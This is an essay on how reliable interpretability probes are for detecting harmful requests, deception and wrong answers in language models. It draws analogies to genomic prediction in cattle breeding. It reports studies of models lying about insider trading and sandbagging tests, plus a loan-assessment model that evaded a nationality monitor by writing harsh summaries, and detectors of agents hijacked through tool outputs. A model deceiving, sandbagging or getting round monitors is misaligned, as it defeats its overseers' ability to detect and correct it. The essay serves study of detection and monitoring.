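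Suppose a researcher copies from the woman's sentence to the man's only the component along the diagonal between the two directions. The sum of the two values rises from −4 to 2 while their difference stays the same, so the result is (0, 2). The second value is now positive, so the network writes "are". It looks as if the network uses gender to choose the verb, although the added neuron has no effect. Sutter and colleagues found such features in real language models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

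Swaps along a probe's direction may have the same flaw. In the birth-year experiment, the swap that worked shows that something along the ridge probe's direction affects the model's answer, but it doesn't prove that the model normally gets the year from that direction.

### How far a circuit counts as understanding

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the optimistic case that research on circuits has moved the field from correlations towards causal accounts of what networks compute. Its best evidence comes from narrow tasks, such as choosing between two names or completing a repeated pattern. For these tasks, researchers can identify particular components and describe what each one contributes, which is more than animal geneticists know about most of the variants that affect milk yield.

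Critics reply that these are fragments. *Unboxing the Black Box* says that most research covers only parts of a network and doesn't provide an understanding of the whole. Barez and colleagues warn that as models grow, the gap between what they can do and what people know about how they do it may widen. Even *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an optimistic paper, acknowledges that researchers don't share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) says that researchers describe mechanisms at different scales and in different forms, so it is often unclear what a given result establishes. Palit and colleagues cite recent work in which structurally different circuits performed the same task, so there may also be more than one correct mechanistic description.

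A reasonable standard for an account of what a model computes is whether it predicts the results of new interventions on new inputs, neither of which was used to develop it. The constructed changes of subject partly meet this standard for very simple sentences. A perfect score from a flexible map does not meet it, because an untrained network can get one too. Lying in an open conversation is a much harder case, partly because researchers still disagree about which answers are lies.

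The attribution graphs explain only part of how Gemma-2-2B represents truth, and they may omit features that the method can't separate. But they still give anyone relying on the truth probe a specific reason to doubt its results on, for example, chemistry statements, which contain no place names for it to respond to.

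## Do probes work on new kinds of input, and does knowing the mechanism help?

To test how much a probe's reliance on cues such as place names matters, researchers can fit it on one kind of text and test it on another, much as breeders train a model on Holsteins and use it to predict the breeding values of Jerseys. Some probes lose little accuracy in these tests, while others miss nearly every case they should detect. Researchers have also tried to make probes more robust by basing them on the parts of a network that produce its answers. Breeders similarly hoped that functional variants would make their predictions more robust, but these variants have so far helped little within a breed.

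### From invented conversations to real ones

McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes only on messages generated by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical records, conversations between doctors and patients, and requests to chatbots. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of medium-sized language models that read the conversations.

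Real use would be somewhat harder than this test, because McKenzie and colleagues removed the conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, and a probe in daily use would have to score those too. GPT-4o also labelled both the training messages and the test conversations, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes, rather than what is high stakes. People who checked some of the labels mostly agreed with them.

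Single words or phrases caused some of the mistakes. One probe flagged a question about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the scores for serious conversations, even though the researchers had tried to filter such giveaway words out of the training data.

Adding 32 labelled conversations from the new setting, taken from the test datasets' development portions, improved the probes. With more of these conversations, the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted to judge the conversations. The invented messages remained useful even with 256 of these labelled examples.

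### A short request in a very long prompt

Kramár and colleagues found a much larger failure in their probes for Gemini. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made the long prompts by surrounding an ordinary or harmful request with code from public collections. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Classifier | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
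|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The result in the first row comes from averaging scores over all the tokens. Suppose a probe gives a score of 10 to each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request and −1 to each ordinary token. The request alone averages 10. When it is surrounded by 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this did not prevent the problem.

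The MultiMax probe uses the highest token scores instead of an average, so the surrounding code can't dilute the request. But a single odd token can then cause a false alarm, which is more likely in a long prompt. The rolling version averages the scores within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 10 among nine ordinary ones averaging −1 would give an average of 0.1, while ten tokens from the harmful request, each scoring 10, would give 10. The actual probe also learns how much weight to give each token.

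Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. The researchers could get a similar result with the rolling windows because they understood how the probe combined its token scores, and they didn't need to know how Gemini represents a cyberattack.

The rolling probe still missed 26% of conversations that became harmful only after several turns, although its training set included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both better pooling and varied training data. Across all nine test sets, the error was 6.2% for the linear probe, 2.6% for the rolling probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with false alarms on everyday requests penalized most. Sending the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

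### Lies in other settings

Deception probes often fail to carry over between situations, and pooling can't explain why. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. In two of them, a model acting as a trader could lie about using inside information. The AUROC was 0.874 when the model answered a direct question about the trade and 0.706 when it wrote a report. The third dataset covered sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and the AUROC was 0.606.

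The activations still contained the information the probe needed. When Yoo and Skapars trained new probes on labelled examples from each test dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.869 on all three, so the original probe had put its weight on the wrong directions. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes the same pattern in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes work well when trained and tested on the same kind of task, but the relationship between activations and correctness seems to change between tasks, especially when answers are long. Similarly, Korean breeders could predict eye muscle area well from markers in Jeju Black cattle only after training on that breed.

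Smaller changes in the input reduce a probe's accuracy less. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a probe to detect when a model had confused which fact in its prompt belonged to whom. The probe still outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models when the prompts contained new vocabulary, new irrelevant text or a different number of distractions.

Yoo and Skapars also looked for directions that would carry over from role-play to the test datasets. They used labels from those datasets to pick the most useful of the 100 largest principal components of the role-play activations. With an average of 14 or 15 of these components, a probe trained on role-play reached 0.929 on the traders' reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. Most of the selected components were not among those the original probe had weighted most heavily.

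Someone monitoring a model for a new kind of lie would not have those labels. So Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the role-play texts at the two extremes of each component, describe the difference, and rate how well it would apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 on the reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The descriptions improved prediction, although nobody had tested whether the model used the directions they described. The experiment covered one model and one training dataset, so other probes may benefit less.

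A probe can score almost perfectly on a new subject by using a shortcut that also worked in training. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a probe on lies about geography and got an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about science and history. Each subject had only 12 facts, and every lie followed the same kind of role-play prompt, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets and concludes that they detect intent rather than a particular subject. But its training prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive, so intent coincided with the instruction in that study too.

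Researchers can even move a probe to a different network, using a method that resembles GBLUP's use of similar animals. Activations from two networks aren't directly comparable, so researchers describe each text by how similar its activations are to those of reference texts in the same network. Nyoma reports an average AUROC of 0.933 when a probe moved to other model families and 0.821 when the way of eliciting lies also changed, though the experiments were very small.

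*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used such similarities to transfer a probe from one set of math problems to another. On the same model, this probe had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary probe. When the model also changed, the AUROC was 0.705. Results on other tasks were less consistent.

### Checking whether the model still computes the answer

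None of these probes depends on knowing how the model produces its output. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether such knowledge would help to predict when a model's answer is correct. They used Llama 3 8B on five tasks:

- **Names.** The model completes sentences such as the one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away.
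- **Prices.** The model says whether an item's price lies between two limits.
- **Facts.** The model recalls facts about people, places and things.
- **Exam questions.** The model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects.
- **Harry Potter.** The model follows an instruction about how to treat questions on Harry Potter.

Researchers had already worked out the main steps for the names and prices tasks, but only partly understood the other three. For each task, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts, as in tests of causal abstraction, to find the directions that held an important intermediate value. They then used these directions in two ways.

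Counterfactual simulation tests whether the value from a new prompt has the right effect in old ones. In the mango sentence, Kristi is the person named second, so the model should answer with the person named first. Suppose we copy the value from this sentence into ten others that the model normally completes correctly. The score is the fraction in which the model now names the first person, so five out of ten gives 0.5. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the value properly for the new prompt, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

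Value probing is faster because it doesn't require running the model again on other prompts. A researcher fits a linear classifier that predicts the value, here "first" or "second", from the same directions. The score is the classifier's confidence in whichever value it predicts, so activations halfway between "first" and "second" count as a sign of a wrong answer. Researchers can set up both methods using only questions the model answered correctly, while an ordinary correctness probe also needs wrong answers.

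Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the probability the model assigned to its own output, and with an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt. They also moved the ordinary probe to where they had found the intermediate value.

| Test | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe, last token | Ordinary probe, causal location | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
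| Names, unchanged | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices, unchanged | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Prices in another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Facts, unchanged | 0.796 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
| Facts in another language | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
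| Facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, unchanged | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, unchanged | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten prompt changes tested, and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage on unchanged prompts was much smaller, and it did slightly worse than the model's confidence on the exam questions. An ordinary probe can use any feature that accompanies correct answers in its training set, but that feature may no longer accompany them when the prompts change.

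Moving the ordinary probe to the causal location is the fairest test of what that location contributes, because nothing else about the probe changes. Across the six changes to the tasks on names, prices and facts, the move raised the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.81. It made almost no difference on the other two tasks, apparently because the last token was already the causal location. Value probing helped less. It averaged 0.75 over all ten changes, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary probe on the last token, and it was clearly worse on unchanged prompts.

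The results also depended on knowing which outputs count as an answer. With prices in another currency format, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 when the researchers specified which outputs meant yes or no. When they used only the probabilities of the first few output tokens, it scored 0.624, no better than an ordinary probe. With longer Harry Potter prompts, the model's confidence in the words of its answer scored highest, at 0.931.

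The choice of changes favored the causal methods. Huang and colleagues altered only details that should not matter to the task, such as the currency sign, so the correct procedure stayed the same. They also relied on a procedure that other researchers had already worked out. For the exam questions, they knew little beyond the multiple-choice format, and none of the causal methods beat the model's confidence on the unchanged questions.

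### The same methods on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tests both causal methods on a messier problem. Two language models wrote programs and then judged whether their own programs were correct. The researchers wanted to predict when a model's verdict was right. They trained each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on new programming problems in the same language or one of the others. The table gives average AUROCs.

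| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods were no better than the non-causal ones in the same language but lost less accuracy in a new one. Value probing's lead over the best non-causal predictor for each language pair averaged 0.042, which was statistically significant. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead.

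Transfer to a different type of programming task was harder. When Campos and colleagues trained predictors on puzzles and tested them on practical tasks, all of them scored below 0.5 for Qwen3-Coder, while the model's own confidence scored 0.552. When they trained on practical tasks and tested on puzzles, value probing scored 0.695 and the ordinary probe 0.516, but the model's confidence scored 0.669, almost as high as value probing.

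The advantage on Qwen3-Coder came from finding the right directions. In a new language, value probing had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 with the six directions the researchers had found, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 with six random directions. The advantage therefore wasn't simply due to using so few directions, which could have made the probe more robust by leaving less room for accidental cues. Value probing did just as well as counterfactual simulation, so copying activations into other prompts added nothing.

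On gpt-oss, directions that controlled the verdict could still be of little use for predicting whether it was right. In some layers, copying them changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but value probing scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language. Huang and colleagues also found early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes the value successfully in those layers whether or not its final answer is correct. Similarly, the myostatin deletion in Belgian Blue cattle has a causal effect but doesn't help rank the animals.

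Most of the causal methods' advantage came from recognizing problems where Qwen3-Coder judged programs badly. When ranking the model's verdicts on different programs for the same problem, all the trained predictors had AUROCs of about 0.62 in a new language. Similarly, genomic predictions based on relatedness can rank families but not full brothers.

Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the program itself was correct. In a new language, value probing had an average AUROC of 0.810 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.790 for the ordinary probe, but neither causal method beat the best non-causal predictor for each pair of languages. For gpt-oss, value probing was significantly worse than the best non-causal predictor. The directions behind a verdict contain the model's judgment of the program, which was often wrong, so even perfect knowledge of how the model reaches a verdict wouldn't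 reveal a bug the model had missed.

### Probes made from features with descriptions

Usually nobody has worked out a procedure like the one for names, so researchers have tried the less demanding approach of building probes from features that people can recognize. Sparse autoencoders, like the one Tiwari and colleagues applied to a truth probe, supply such features. A sparse autoencoder turns a token's activations into tens of thousands of feature strengths, almost all zero, and then reconstructs the activations from them. It is trained, without labels, to reconstruct the activations closely while using few features.

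Researchers then describe each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. To build a probe, they choose the features whose average strength differs most between two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless, and fit a weighted sum of them. They hoped that a probe with a few recognizable features would pick up fewer accidental cues than one with thousands of activations. But a description is weaker evidence than a causal test, just as activity in the udder is weaker evidence about a DNA variant than an experiment that changes the variant.

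Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoder probes with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to several ordinary methods improved accuracy, using separate validation examples to choose a method for each dataset. With plenty of training data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and average test accuracy fell slightly. Adding the probes also brought no average improvement when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. A direct comparison on training sets with wrong labels showed no benefit either.

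On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. The feature was not active at all on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was right for English but didn't indicate that the feature would fail on French.

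Autoencoder probes won less often against stronger baselines. They won on 19.6% of 60 datasets when they could use every token in a text and ordinary probes could use only the last one, but on only 8.7% when ordinary probes could also use every token. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a blog post about the project, describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results disappeared when the researchers looked for a better baseline.

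At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a similar result when detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with unfamiliar instructions added. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on the new prompts. A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, and one with about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

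Part of the trouble was that the autoencoder had lost information, since an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations also did worse on the new prompts than one on the original activations. But the features helped the researchers notice that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before comparing the probes, so the ordinary probes also benefited from this discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used a punctuation feature to notice that, in one dataset, text written by AI ended in a period more often than text written by people. They could also have found this with an ordinary probe.

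*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the opposite result. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wrote it with its client Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, so both had a commercial interest in a success. The probes looked for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. To protect privacy, the researchers trained the probes on invented messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. Autoencoder probes found considerably more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten put the autoencoder probes into use.

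Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including a larger change between training and test data, an autoencoder with fewer features, and the use of Japanese. The task also involved labelling individual tokens instead of whole prompts. The choice of classifier may also matter. The main probes used decision trees, which split the data on one number at a time. This suits autoencoder features better than raw activations, whose individual numbers often have no meaning. Goodfire's attention probes don't have this limitation, and they came closer to the autoencoder probes but still did worse on real messages. A smaller language model trained for the task matched the autoencoder probes at finding the exact personal data, and did better when partial matches counted.

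### When causal knowledge improves prediction

Causal knowledge helped most clearly when researchers knew a procedure that the model should follow, the new prompts left that procedure intact, and the goal was to predict the model's own success. Lie detection meets the last condition, because lying is something the model does. But nobody has a procedure for lying in open conversation comparable to the one for names, and the model might lie differently in a new situation.

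Training on labelled examples of the new situation is often a simpler fix. It improved the high-stakes probes, and probes trained on the test datasets did better than every attempt to apply a role-play probe to sandbagging. But researchers often lack examples of deception that they can label with confidence, so better knowledge of the mechanism would be especially valuable for deception probes.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks made a related objection to DeepMind's experiment. He argued that limiting a probe to a few autoencoder features tests whether simple probes generalize better, which they might not do even if the features were perfect. He said a fairer test would let people use their understanding to keep or exclude particular features. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the large gap between the two kinds of probe was still evidence against autoencoders,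 since good autoencoders should have found the concepts needed for such an important task.

Marks's own example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies, trained on data in which profession and gender coincide. It has the same problem as the lie detector whose training lies were all about money. A researcher who can't collect biographies in which profession and gender don't coincide can instead find the features that represent gender and remove them. Marks and his colleagues did this successfully, but he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

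## What can justify trusting a predictor nobody understands?

Someone who removes gender from a classifier of professions still has to test it on biographies that break the usual link between gender and profession. Dairy breeders can similarly test a bull's score against his daughters' milk records, but how much trust the test justifies depends on how people use the score. A farmer who buys semen from twenty bulls can tolerate several that disappoint, while a company that uses a probe to catch a rare and dangerous request may not be able to tolerate a single miss.

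### How breeders test their scores

In forward validation, breeders delete the latest records, fit the model to the rest, and predict the values of animals that were too young to have records at the cutoff. Then they compare the predictions with what happened. *Dimensionality of genomic information and performance of the Algorithm*, for example, used 2,948 young Holstein bulls that had no daughters in the shortened data and at least 30 in the full data. According to *Genomic selection models substantially improve the accuracy of genetic merit predictions*, a study of rainbow trout, tests on young genotyped animals became standard when genomic selection arrived. Gianola warns that repeated random cross-validation may give only an upper bound on how well a method predicts.

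Interbull, which makes bull evaluations comparable between countries, has a formal version of this test. Mäntysaari, Liu and VanRaden (2010), in *Interbull Validation Test for Genomic Evaluations*, describe how it works. A country deletes its last four years of records and recalculates its GEBVs. It then takes the bulls that had no daughters in the shortened data but now have the equivalent of more than 20, and fits the line

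later daughter performance = b₀ + b₁ × early GEBV

If the early scores were right on average, b₀ should be 0 and b₁ should be 1. A slope of 0.8 would mean that the predicted differences between young bulls were 25% too large. The early GEBVs must also explain notably more of the variation in later performance than pedigree predictions do. The reason for testing, according to slides from ICAR (2010), the international organization for livestock recording, is that "Any evaluation needs to provide evidence about its predictive ability".

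The choice of test bulls can also lower the slope. If a country has genotyped only its more promising bulls, the test covers a narrower range of animals and the expected slope falls. In an example from Mäntysaari and colleagues, leaving the worst 25% of bulls ungenotyped lowers the expected slope from 1 to 0.77. They therefore adjust the expected slope, and a country passes if its slope is within two standard errors of the adjusted value. A small country has large standard errors and could pass with a rather poor slope, so they suggest using more than 150 test bulls. The German Society for Animal Production (DGfZ, 2012) reported from an Interbull meeting that by 2012 a country failed only if its slope was significantly too low, meaning it had overrated its young bulls.

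Overrating was a real problem. Legarra and Reverter (2018), in *Semi-parametric estimates of population accuracy and bias of predictions of breeding values*, recall that early genomic evaluations gave top young bulls scores that their daughters later failed to justify. Their own method, called LR for linear regression, compares two predictions for the same animals, an early one from partial data and a later one from all the data. It uses three main statistics:

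- Bias is the average early prediction minus the average later prediction, and should be 0.
- Dispersion is the slope of the later predictions on the early ones, and should be 1.
- The correlation between the two sets should equal the early accuracy divided by the later accuracy.

Suppose four young bulls have early predictions of 100, 200, 300 and 400 kg of milk, and later ones of 120, 180, 240 and 300 kg. The correlation is 1, so the early predictions ranked the bulls perfectly, but the bias is 40 kg and the slope is only 0.6. A breeder choosing among these four bulls would still choose correctly. But a breeder comparing the best of them with an older bull, reliably known to be worth 350 kg, would pick the young bull because of its early prediction of 400 kg and get one worth 300 kg.

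The slopes are often close to 1. *Genomic evaluation of carcass traits of Korean beef cattle Hanwoo* found slopes between 0.97 and 1.06 for four traits in 480 cows and 419 steers. The early genomic predictions explained 63% to 75% of the variation in the later ones, compared with 40% to 59% for predictions without genomic data. *Multi‐Breed Genomic Predictions for Average Daily Gain*, a study of Italian beef cattle, hid about four and a half years of records and treated slopes within 15% of 1 as acceptable.

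Breeders can use the LR method without knowing any true breeding values. But the same model produces both sets of predictions, so a mistake that affects both equally may go unnoticed. For instance, if well-run farms prefer one family of bulls, a model that ignores farms could overrate that family in both sets. *On the ability of the LR method to detect bias* examines similar risks from pedigree errors and from herds with too few genetic links to one another.

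Evaluation centers also publish a reliability for each animal. Legarra and Reverter distinguish this from accuracy across a population, which is useful for comparing models and predicting genetic progress. A farmer judging the risk of choosing a particular bull needs the individual figure. Breeders refit their models as new records arrive, so an inaccurate score for a young bull becomes more accurate once his daughters give milk.

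### What a probe's users can copy

A company could run forward validation on a probe by fitting it to last year's conversations and testing it on this year's. It could check the slope and the bias, and refit the probe whenever the language model changes. It could also adapt Interbull's comparison of genomic predictions with pedigree predictions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proposes comparing a probe with a classifier that has only the text available at the same moment. A network calculates its activations from its input, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the complete input lacks. At best, a probe makes the information in the input easier to extract.

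All of this requires later records that show what was true. For requests about cyberattacks, people can read a sample of conversations and judge which were harmful. Smith and colleagues explain why even a careful reader may be unable to label lies. They distinguish three levels of deception. A stick insect deceives predators with the shape of its body. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues want a detector for deception like the poker player's, since developers can often find and correct simpler kinds by watching what a model does.

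One of their cases is a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, and the summaries look the same either way. Researchers would have to change the situation in several ways to see whether the model's behavior depended on what it believed about its readers. Getting a single label could therefore take a research project, which is far more work than weighing milk for a breeding record.

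Waiting doesn't solve the problem either, because a successful lie may never come to light.

### When errors average out

Even with good labels, two equally accurate predictors can deserve different amounts of trust. Without the generation interval, the formula for a breeder's yearly gain becomes the expected gain from one round of selection:

R = i × r × σ

Here r is the accuracy and σ is the genetic standard deviation. The selection intensity, i, is the average score of the selected animals, in standard deviations above the mean. For the top 5% of a normal distribution, i is about 2.06. With an accuracy of 0.6, the gain is 2.06 × 0.6, or about 1.24 genetic standard deviations. If breeders select both parents this way, the calves will on average exceed the old population by that amount.

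This is 60% of what perfect knowledge would give, even though the predictor explains only 36% of the variance in breeding values. Individual mistakes are common. If true and predicted values follow normal distributions, about 7% of the selected animals have true breeding values below average, which is three or four in a group of fifty. The breeder doesn't need to know which ones, because the better animals more than make up for them.

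A probe that catches 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm for only 1% of harmless ones would look much more accurate. The table shows how it would perform over a million conversations as harmful requests become rarer.

| Harmful requests | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
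| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

The probe and its AUROC are the same in every row. In the last row, more than 99% of its alarms are false, and it still misses five harmful requests. If any one of those five could cause a disaster, catching the other 95 doesn't make up for missing it.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same calculation for a defense that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the defense's interventions are correct. When 0.1% are attacks, only 8.3% are correct, though cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would bring the figure back to almost 47.6%. Whether 8.3% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Many false alarms are tolerable if each one leads to a phone call to confirm a large bank transfer, but not if each one blocks an ordinary call.

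Real detectors show the same drop. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If only 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. The share of correct alerts also depends on how difficult the harmless cases are. With 2% attacks, it was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all were difficult.

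A probe can be useful even when most of its alarms are false, if an alarm only triggers a second check. In the last row of the table, about one in 106 flagged conversations contains a harmful request, compared with one in 10,000 conversations overall. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the probe, about 47% of the conversations flagged by both would be harmful. Detectors that rely on similar cues won't be independent, though, and the second detector would miss some of the harmful requests that the probe caught.

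Breeders predict rare events too. *Validation of single‐step GBLUP genomic predictions from threshold models* applied the LR method to deaths among chickens, a yes-or-no trait with a low incidence. But breeders use such scores to choose parents whose chicks will die less often on average, so they don't need to identify which chicks will die.

### Setting an alarm

A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at a strict threshold, as McKenzie and colleagues' probe did. Gao tested monitors that combined activations with information from the text. With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, a monitor for high-stakes requests caught 64% of them despite an AUROC of 0.957, and one that predicted refusals caught 72% despite an AUROC of 0.935.

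An activation monitor for AI agents did far worse. It was meant to predict whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of 38 cases. Gao treats this as insufficient evidence, because the study plan called for at least 40 cases. Related monitors, with thresholds meant to allow a 10% false-alarm rate, had rates of 19% to 20% on the test data.

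Repeated checks make false alarms more common. If a probe checks an agent ten times during a harmless task, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

With twenty checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A researcher who reports only the error rate per check can therefore badly underestimate how often the alarm will interrupt someone's work.

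Setting a strict threshold also takes many harmless examples. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. If more than 5% of all harmless cases scored above that threshold, the chance that none of the m examples did would be less than 0.95ᵐ. This bound falls below 5% when m reaches 59, so Gao gives 59 as the minimum for 95% confidence. Ten versions of the same task count as one example. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 examples, too few even if 10% of harmless cases were allowed above the threshold, so the procedure set no threshold.

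By the same formula, establishing a limit of one false alarm in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent harmless examples. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the probe in the table would need a false-alarm rate of roughly that limit for half its alarms to be right, and it would still have to catch 95% of harmful requests at the stricter threshold.

### Is a good record enough?

Philosophers who defend opaque predictors often argue that where causal knowledge is poor, people should test a predictor carefully, use it only for the tasks on which it has passed, and not reject it for lack of an explanation. Many of their examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and the reason lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible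 from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

I think this argument works well for breeding, where forward validation does much of what a trial does for a drug. The argument is weaker for lie detectors. Patients can report whether a drug relieved their pain, but researchers can't run the corresponding trial if they can't tell which answers were lies. Critics of opaque medical systems also object that doctors and patients have to act on a prediction, and may do better with a slightly less accurate system that they can interpret. A trial could settle that question too, if it measured patients' health as well as the predictor's accuracy.

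Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a more general account of when people may believe the results of a computer simulation with too many steps for anyone to check. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup more likely, while a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. Durán and Formanek add that researchers must have reasons to consider the process reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons:

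- verification that the program calculates what it should, and validation against the world;
- robustness, meaning that different models agree;
- a history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge.

Four kinds of evidence support trusting GBLUP. VanRaden's two ways of calculating it gave nearly identical scores, many of its predictions have matched the later performance of bulls' daughters, BayesB usually ranks dairy bulls about as accurately, and breeders have used genomic scores for nearly two decades. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they use the same markers and records and could all fail in another breed. A deception probe's arithmetic is also easy to verify, but such probes have a short track record, and validating them requires reliable labels for when a model is being deceptive, which are hard to get.

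*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time. The probe in the last row of the table is reliable by that definition, because it gives the right answer for 99% of conversations, but almost all of its alarms are false. A program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. Reliabilists can answer that reliability must be judged separately for each kind of output, and I think they have to give this answer.

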